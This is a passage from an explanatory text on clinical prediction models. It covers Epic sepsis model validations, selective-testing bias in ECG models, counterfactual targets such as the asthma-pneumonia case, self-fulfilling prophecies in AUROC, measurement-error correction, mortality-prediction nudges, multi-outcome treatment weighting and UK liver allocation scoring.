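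Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine over 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. They replaced the billing label with a combination of national surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group that stood to benefit most from a warning.

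*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the hospital had already paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 results, objecting that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUROC, which covers every threshold. The Michigan team attributed the gap between its results and Epic's to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The team thought billing codes were too imprecise to be meaningful to a hospital or its patients.

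### Did the scores come before the doctors' suspicions?

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 cases of sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. (Lactate is a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.) In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A prediction score could therefore come before the patient met the criteria but after the clinician had begun to act.

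The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before anyone had placed such an order, the ranking was no better than chance. Removing the scores that followed a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order. Removing those that followed an order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this fits the idea that the model's scores reflected that suspicion. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early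 sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

Earlier predictions are also harder because less has happened to the patient. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. Reliance on clinicians' orders therefore probably explains part of Epic's drop, but much of it may come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early. The study covered a single medical centre.

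The model's first version also performed poorly in two county emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) concluded that its sensitivity was too low to be useful and that random alerts would have done about as well on some measures. The researchers point out that the alerts, which were live throughout, may have prompted orders for antibiotics and cultures, and that these orders could have altered the scores.

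### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past data. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), Epic also changed the training label to Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

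Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of the new version so far, with 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores that came before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site. This is a real improvement on the problem that Kamran and colleagues had found.

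False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would need to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours.

Other tests of the second version support the same conclusion, although its measured performance depends on the scoring method. Tuttle and colleagues cite a validation in 35,076 emergency department encounters, where the AUROC was 0.90. In their own study of 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston, the AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The first method is generous to the model because it uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and from the entire stay for everyone else, most of whom went home within hours.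 With the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The study is a preprint, and they tested the model without local adjustment.

The Boston study eases the worry that alerts may have influenced which patients were labelled as having sepsis at the four sites. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records, they count an infection as suspected only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert. Alerts were live at the four sites, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. In the Boston study the model ran silently, so its scores could not have prompted any orders, and it still achieved 0.86 by the more generous method.

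Like the old label, the revised one misses patients with sepsis whom clinicians never treated for it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study included no patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics. A model may warn doctors hours earlier about patients they will eventually treat, but none of these validations can show whether it also finds patients they would have missed altogether. If it flagged such a patient, the analysis would count a false alarm.

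### When testing makes undetectable disease look predictable

A model can also learn to rank patients backwards. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. The study's models use only an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the syndrome change the ECG in characteristic ways, but patients with unstable angina can have a normal ECG. Doctors must thread a catheter into the arteries to examine them properly, and they do this only for selected patients.

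Doctors may catheterise a patient because of an alarming ECG, but they catheterise one with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are therefore more likely to be ill than other patients with normal ECGs. A model trained on catheterised patients' ECGs, without their symptoms or blood tests, will learn to associate a normal ECG with disease.

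The study divides the target into a part that the ECG can reveal and a part, $Y_U$, that has no relation to the ECG in the whole population. Let $\pi_U$ be the share of patients with $Y_U$. For patients whose ECG is $x$, let $a(x)$ be the chance of testing if they have $Y_U$ and $b(x)$ the chance if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of $Y_U$ among tested patients are

$$\frac{\pi_U}{1-\pi_U} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

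Among untested patients, the second fraction becomes $(1-a(x))/(1-b(x))$. If hidden disease makes people with normal ECGs much more likely to be tested, $a/b$ is large for them, and they look risky in the training data. For people with alarming ECGs, whom doctors test anyway, $a/b$ is close to 1.

Applying these formulas to the study's simulation settings shows how much the results can change. In that simulation, 70% of all cases are undetectable from the ECG, and whether a patient is tested depends strongly on symptoms.

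| ECG | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least abnormal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model could estimate every risk in the "tested" column perfectly and still rank untested patients in the wrong order. In the simulation, the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.38. The ranking reversed only when selective testing and undetectable disease were both present. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones made no difference when the weights used only the ECG. It worked when the weights used each patient's true chance of being tested, including the effect of symptoms, but a developer would rarely know this.

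The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real patients by training three ECG models on catheterised emergency patients at an American hospital to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. The state of untested patients' arteries was unknown, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute outcome for them. The AUROCs for this group were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

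They also trained separate models for different diagnoses on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone catheterisation, and applied the models to the American patients. Among the untested patients, the model for heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery reached 0.709. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 30.5% in the highest. The figure for the unstable angina model was 0.310, and the event rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7% as its scores rose. The figure for a model of the whole syndrome was 0.517, because its highest and lowest scores both went with high risk. The whole syndrome was a poor training target for a model limited to the ECG, although doctors would regard it as the natural thing to predict.

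Part of the angina result may have a simpler explanation. Every patient in Chongqing had been catheterised, and many of those without unstable angina were having heart attacks. A model trained to identify unstable angina in this group can learn to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against it, and will then give low scores to people in danger. Consistent with this explanation, the angina model also tended to give lower scores to catheterised Americans who had cardiac events than to those who did not (0.402). The explanation does not apply to the three models trained on stents and surgery, so their reversal is better evidence for the mechanism. However, cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for missed disease, and some patients may go untested because they are too ill for the procedure.

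### Training on patients' reports of pain

A clinician's judgement can be a reasonable label if somebody judges every patient in the dataset, as when specialists grade a full set of scans. This avoids selective testing, but the model still learns the graders' idea of what counts as disease. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tried a different label in a study of knee osteoarthritis, *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021).

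Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from studies of British patients in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from factors outside the knee, such as stress or poorer access to treatment, or from damage inside the knee that the grades don't measure.

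The researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The data came from a long-running research project that X-rayed and questioned participants on a schedule, so pain scores did not depend on whether a doctor had thought it worth asking. Black patients reported more pain, and the researchers calculated how much of this racial gap disappeared when they compared patients with the same severity. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

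A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades could at best have matched them, leaving the same pain unexplained. This network detected something in the images that the grades omit. Surgeons use such grades when deciding who should get a knee replacement. The network explained less of the gap when the researchers trained it on a less diverse group of patients.

Pain scores are also a proxy, because people with similar knees may report different amounts of pain depending on depression, sleep, medication or what they expect their answers to lead to. If these factors differ between groups, pain scores will have the same kind of label bias as costs. Restricting the model to the X-ray gives some protection, because it can predict only pain that goes with something visible in the image. But Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that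 neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays. A network could in principle predict more pain for Black patients by recognising their race, without finding any damage. A painful knee also may not improve after surgery, and the knee study did not test whether choosing patients by the network's score would reduce their pain.

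## Accurate predictions that lead to worse decisions

A surgeon considering a knee replacement needs to know how much pain the patient would have with and without the operation. Most clinical models instead predict what will happen if clinicians keep treating such patients as they have in the past, and even perfectly recorded labels would not change this.

Let $Y = 1$ if a patient dies, let $X$ be the patient's recorded details and let $A$ be the treatment. Write $Y(a)$ for what would happen under treatment $a$, whether or not the patient gets it. Statisticians call this a counterfactual or potential outcome. A model trained on past records estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, which blends the results of all the treatments that clinicians chose:

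$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid X) \times P(Y(a)=1 \mid X, A=a)$$

Someone choosing a treatment needs to know $P(Y(a)=1 \mid X)$, the probability of the outcome for a patient with characteristics $X$ under treatment $a$, for each option separately. A single prediction that averages over the treatments past patients received can lead to the wrong choice if clinicians have been giving some patients much better care than others.

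### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who don't need a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project also tested a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

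The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) calls this the likely cause and reports that the explanation came from conversations between the computer scientists and doctors. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

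Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% die at home, and that hospitals send 90% of them to intensive care. The records will show a death rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. About 11% of all the patients in the project's data died, so a model would class the asthmatic patients as low-risk. A hospital that followed the model would send them home, where 25% of them would die instead of 5%. It might give the intensive care bed to a patient whose risk of death is 15% with or without it.

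The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have repaired the neural networks too, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody would notice. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

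Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets, covering 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of model that adds together a separate risk curve for each input and a few interactions between pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and a doctor can inspect and redraw each curve. The model still learned the asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

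A readable model helps people notice a suspicious pattern. Setting the weight on asthma to zero then stops the model from treating asthma as protective, though other inputs, such as wheezing, may carry some of the same information. But the hospital still has no estimate of how many asthmatic patients would die if sent home.

### The right label for the wrong question

The pneumonia data recorded deaths correctly, and death was the outcome the doctors cared about. But the labels recorded whether patients died under the care they received, while the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and the target as the labels record it.

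This differs from using a poor proxy, such as cost for health need, which a developer can replace if a better measure is available. Here the data record the right kind of outcome, death, but under the care patients actually received rather than under equal care. No hospital can record what would have happened under equal care to patients it treated differently. Better record-keeping therefore won't remove the bias, and neither will more data from the same hospital, because its doctors will go on treating asthmatic patients differently. Tal extends the argument to diagnosis, where doctors want to know what a timely and accurate test would show, but the labels depend on whom doctors chose to test.

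Tal rejects the objection that machine learning was never meant to predict counterfactual outcomes, and that a model that fits the real world well is therefore accurate. In Tal's view, this confuses the labels with what people want to predict. Scientists who maintain atomic clocks make the same distinction. The official second is defined by a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can achieve, so physicists estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal and report the uncertainty. Tal would like developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, against the counterfactual target and with a margin of error, but accepts that methods for doing this in machine learning are at an early stage.

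Physicists agree on the ideal conditions for comparing clocks, but medicine has no equivalent agreement. "The same care" could mean intensive care for everyone or antibiotics at home for everyone, and the two would give different rankings. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs both predictions. Tal recognises that choosing between treatments may require several counterfactual predictions, and that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about which conditions to hold equal.

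### When harm makes a model look better

If a hospital had used the pneumonia score, asthmatic patients sent home would have died more often than predicted, and the model's AUROC would have fallen. That fall would have warned anyone monitoring the model, but only after the deaths. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model's AUROC can also stay the same or even rise when its use harms patients.

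In one hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping and now treats only those who don't benefit.

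For example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% with fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow-growing treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

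When a model gives only two different scores, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as the paper's 2023 preprint shows. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors who had the higher score, which rises from 60 of 100 to 60 of 80. Specificity is the share of those who died who had the lower score, which rises from 60 of 100 to 80 of 120. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than the others. Withholding an effective treatment led to 20 more deaths and widened the gap between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

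Conversely, a helpful model can score worse once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks when nobody takes a preventive drug. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors prescribe the drug to them, and their heart attacks fall to 15. The AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would lose a treatment policy that had prevented 15 heart attacks.

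Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out how to interpret a change in AUROC for every version of this simple situation:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Treatment before the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
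| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table depends on whether the AUROC rises or falls after deployment, not on how high it was before, so a very accurate model can be as harmful as a mediocre one. The researchers intend the table for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without proper testing, not for approving new ones. They suggest that a benefit of this kind might also explain low AUROCs such as the one Wong and colleagues found for the first Epic Sepsis Model, but they offer no evidence for this.

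### Calibration before and after

Checking calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is good. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% survived. In the heart attack example, the model predicted a 30% risk, and 15% of patients had heart attacks. Both observed rates were half the predicted rate, but outcomes were worse than predicted in the first example and better in the second.

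Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if a policy treats patients with characteristic $x$ and 0 if it does not. When a model changes the policy, the rate of the outcome among these patients changes by

$$\big(\pi_{\text{after}}(x) - \pi_{\text{before}}(x)\big) \times \big(P(Y(1)=1 \mid x) - P(Y(0)=1 \mid x)\big)$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. For survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, the product is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20, the drop in the first table. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if the product is zero for every group, meaning that either the group's treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. The researchers conclude that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

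That conclusion holds only for the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre had instead stopped treating slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that was not helping them, which was why the centre changed its policy.

The researchers proved their results for the case of one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without any extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so the results show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. They suggest it could arise with prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook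 from overtreatment. They do not claim that these scores have harmed anyone.

Retraining can entrench the mistake. A new model trained on the centre's later records would predict that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, which would seem to justify withholding treatment from them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of using a model to rule out venovenous ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. If this excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, nobody will find out whether improvements in ECMO have made it worthwhile for them.

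Learning can fail even when the prediction does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, if staff withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, the record looks the same as for someone they could have saved. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This would help, but doctors probably had reasons for treating those patients, so those patients may not resemble others with poor predictions.

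### Correcting for a proxy and a treatment together

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, or the difference treatment makes. Such models need data from either large randomised trials with detailed patient information or ordinary records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. They also need to predict the right outcome, and often the only one recorded is a proxy.

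Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) address both problems in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. Treatment can change how well a proxy works, so they used data from the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to calculate how often the cost label misclassified patients' medical need. Among people outside the programme, the label counted 37% of those without the need as having it, and missed 39% of those with it. Among people in the programme, the figures were 64% and 13%. This is consistent with enrolled patients getting closer attention and therefore having higher costs. Selection may also contribute, because the programme chose patients partly for their high predicted costs.

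Let $\eta^*_t(x)$ be the true chance that a patient with details $x$ would have the outcome under treatment $t$, and $\eta_t(x)$ the chance that the proxy would record it. If $\alpha_t$ is the false positive rate under that treatment and $\beta_t$ the false negative rate, then

$$\eta_t(x) = (1-\beta_t)\,\eta^*_t(x) + \alpha_t\,(1-\eta^*_t(x)), \quad \text{so} \quad \eta^*_t(x) = \frac{\eta_t(x) - \alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}$$

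If 70% of a group of enrolled patients have high costs, the error rates above imply that (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.23, or 26%, are in real need. In a group outside the programme where only 50% have high costs, the share in real need is (0.50 − 0.37) / 0.24, or 54%. Patients in the second group are about twice as likely to need care, even though fewer of them have high costs.

The full method builds this correction into training. It first estimates the two error rates for each treatment, then each patient's chance of having received that treatment. It then trains a model on the patients who did receive it, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it, so that the weighted group resembles the whole population. It also adjusts the training penalty so that, on average, fitting the proxy is equivalent to fitting the true outcome.

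The method depends on several assumptions:

- The proxy's error rates are the same for all patients on a given treatment, once their true outcome is taken into account, and the two rates add up to less than 1.
- The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the treatment the patient received.
- The model's inputs include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.

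The first assumption is doubtful for the cost label, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that it understated need more for Black patients than for White patients. Guerdan and colleagues say, however, that their method can be combined with others that let error rates vary. The third assumption fails if doctors act on something they see but do not record, such as how breathless a patient looks. The fourth would fail in the pneumonia case if hospitals had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, because no statistical method could estimate from the records how such patients do at home.

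The error rates are also hard to know. One way to estimate them is to assume that patients of a certain kind almost never have the true outcome, and to count any positive labels among them as false. Small mistakes in these estimates matter. If the false positive rate for enrolled patients were 60% instead of 64%, the estimated share in need would rise from 26% to 37%. In experiments based on data from randomised trials in healthcare and employment, Guerdan and colleagues found that correcting for only one of the two problems left models considerably unreliable. The experiments were partly simulated because the researchers needed to know the true outcomes to check the results.

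### Predicting death to prompt a conversation

Some actions need only the ordinary prediction. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reports that forecasting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in the field. A doctor can use the forecast to start a serious illness conversation, instead of to withhold treatment. This conversation covers what patients understand about their illness, what matters most to them and what treatment they want. Most people with cancer die without a record of such a conversation, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months.

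*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania Health System, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. An algorithm used health records to predict each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. All the clinics began with usual care, then switched to the new system in random order, a few at a time (a stepped-wedge design).

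After the switch, clinicians received a weekly email showing how many of these conversations they and their colleagues had each held. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week whose predicted risk was at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, clinicians also got a text message reminding them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient. Over the first 16 weeks of the rollout, conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients.

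*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's results at 40 weeks, when it included 20,506 patients. The increase had largely lasted, with conversations at 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients, compared with 3.4% under usual care. Conversations also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% among patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had become used to thinking about prognosis.

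The effects on care near the end of life were mixed. Among patients who died, 7.5% received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days with the new system, compared with 10.4% without it. After adjusting for clinic and time period, the researchers estimated a 75% reduction in the odds (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%). This is much larger than the raw difference suggests, and only 24 patients in the usual-care group received these treatments, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hospice enrolment, intensive care use and deaths in hospital did not differ significantly. The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, or whether their care matched their stated wishes.

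The trial also cannot show how much the predictions contributed, because clinicians received the emails, lists and texts together. Clinicians under usual care were already getting weekly emails about their own and their colleagues' conversations, so peer comparison alone probably does not explain the increase. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, a later study in community hospitals, used simpler messages about patients' 30-day risk. Doctors who received a message were five times as likely to discuss goals of care before discharge as doctors who received none about matched patients, but the study was not randomised.

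The Pennsylvania algorithm would have been dangerous as a rule for rationing chemotherapy. Of the 2,261 patients it flagged as high-risk, 795 (35%) had died by the end of follow-up. Refusing treatment to everyone flagged would have denied it to many people with longer to live, and the algorithm had not estimated whether treatment would help any of them. A conversation does much less damage when the prediction is wrong, because a patient who lives for years can still benefit from having discussed what matters. The patient can also raise considerations the algorithm left out, such as whether another month of treatment is worth being in and out of hospital.

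## One outcome when patients have several at stake

A system that optimises only for survival can recommend the wrong treatment for a patient who also cares about independence, pain or time spent in clinics, even if its labels are accurate and it correctly predicts each treatment's effects.

### How different weights reverse the best choice

A patient's interest can be written as a weighted sum of outcomes. Let $y_i(a)$ be how well treatment $a$ is likely to turn out on outcome $i$, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Let $w_i$ be how much the patient cares about that outcome, with the weights adding up to 1:

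$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i \, y_i(a)$$

Margaret, a hypothetical 78-year-old with a tumour, can have a major operation or take a drug that slows the tumour's growth. The first row of the table gives her chance of surviving two years, and the other rows score her quality of life while she is alive.

| Outcome | Operation | Drug | Weights if survival matters most | Weights if independence matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
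| Survival | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Living at home | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Freedom from pain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Freedom from treatment burden | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With the first set of weights, the operation scores 0.70 and the drug 0.63. With the second, the operation scores 0.56 and the drug 0.68. A model that maximised survival would recommend the operation either way. But the operation is better for Margaret only if her weight on survival is greater than her weight on living at home plus two and a half times her weight on treatment burden, and medical records don't contain these weights.

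Maximising one outcome does no harm if the same treatment is best on every outcome, or if the treatments differ only on the one being maximised. Antibiotics for bacterial meningitis improve survival and protect the brain, so a system that maximised only survival would still choose correctly. Even when outcomes conflict, maximising one gives the right answer if the weighted gain on it exceeds the weighted losses on the others, so the danger is greatest when a small gain comes with large losses.

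Patients weigh survival against the condition in which they would survive. Fried, Bradley and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the Treatment Preferences of Seriously Ill Patients*, interviewed 226 people aged 60 or over who had a limited life expectancy. Nearly all (98.7%) would accept a treatment with little burden that returned them to their current health, if the alternative was death. Of these, 74.4% would refuse it if they would survive with severe physical disability, and 88.8% if they would survive with severe cognitive impairment. The questions were hypothetical, and people sometimes adapt to disabilities they had dreaded.

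The formula is also limited because a weighted sum adds each outcome separately, while many of these patients said they valued survival only if they kept their abilities. A more realistic formula would make the value of survival depend on the patient's condition, and a survival-only target would then be even harder to justify.

### Twelve drugs for one patient

Medicine had this problem before AI, because most clinical guidelines cover one disease at a time. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) examines American and international guidelines for nine common chronic diseases. It then works out what would happen if a doctor followed all the relevant guidelines for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate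 severity.

She would take 12 drugs in 19 daily doses, at five times between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. After one of them, a weekly tablet for her bones, she would have to sit upright for half an hour. She would also have 14 other things to do, such as checking her feet, exercising on most days and following several dietary rules. Without prescription insurance, the drugs would cost her $406 a month. The researchers had tried to keep the plan simple and cheap, choosing generic drugs and the least frequent doses where they could.

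Some of the treatments would work against each other. The anti-inflammatory drug for her joints can raise blood pressure and make her diuretic less effective, and the diuretic can raise blood sugar. If diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet, she would be expected to do weight-bearing exercise for her bones under one guideline but might need to avoid it under another.

None of the nine guidelines discussed the total burden of treatment on patients or carers. Only the diabetes guideline compared patients' life expectancy with the time a treatment takes to work. Seven mentioned patients' preferences, often without explaining how to use them.

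Boyd and colleagues were most worried about insurers paying doctors according to how closely they followed such guidelines. A doctor who left out some of the drugs for good reasons could score worse than one who prescribed everything. The study applied guidelines that are now more than 20 years old to one invented patient, and it did not measure whether anybody came to harm. But the same problem can arise under other guidelines if each treatment improves the outcome its guideline targets and no guideline counts the burden of the whole plan.

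### Ranking liver patients by years gained

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate most livers from adult donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. The score comes from conventional statistical models of survival, not modern machine learning, but it ranks patients automatically. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 inputs about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor. Each liver is offered first to the highest-ranked patient of compatible blood group and similar weight.

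NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as estimated five-year survival after a transplant of that liver minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. If $T_1$ is how long the patient would live with the transplant and $T_0$ how long without it, one can write this as

$$\text{TBS} = E[\min(T_1, 5)] - E[\min(T_0, 5)]$$

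This approach avoids the error in the pneumonia models because it compares predictions for the same patient with and without treatment. It is still narrow, because it leaves out anything that happens after five years and the patient's quality of life during those years.

Suppose that Aisha, 28, would live an average of 2.9 of the next five years on the waiting list and 4.7 with a transplant. Brian, 63, would live 2.0 and 4.4. Aisha gains 1.8 years and Brian 2.4, so Brian gets the liver. If the score counted whole lifetimes, and a transplant gave Aisha another 30 years and Brian another 12, she would come first. Most recipients survive all five years, so under the five-year cap a young patient can score only slightly higher than an older one for survival after the operation. The ranking then depends mainly on who would die soonest without a transplant.

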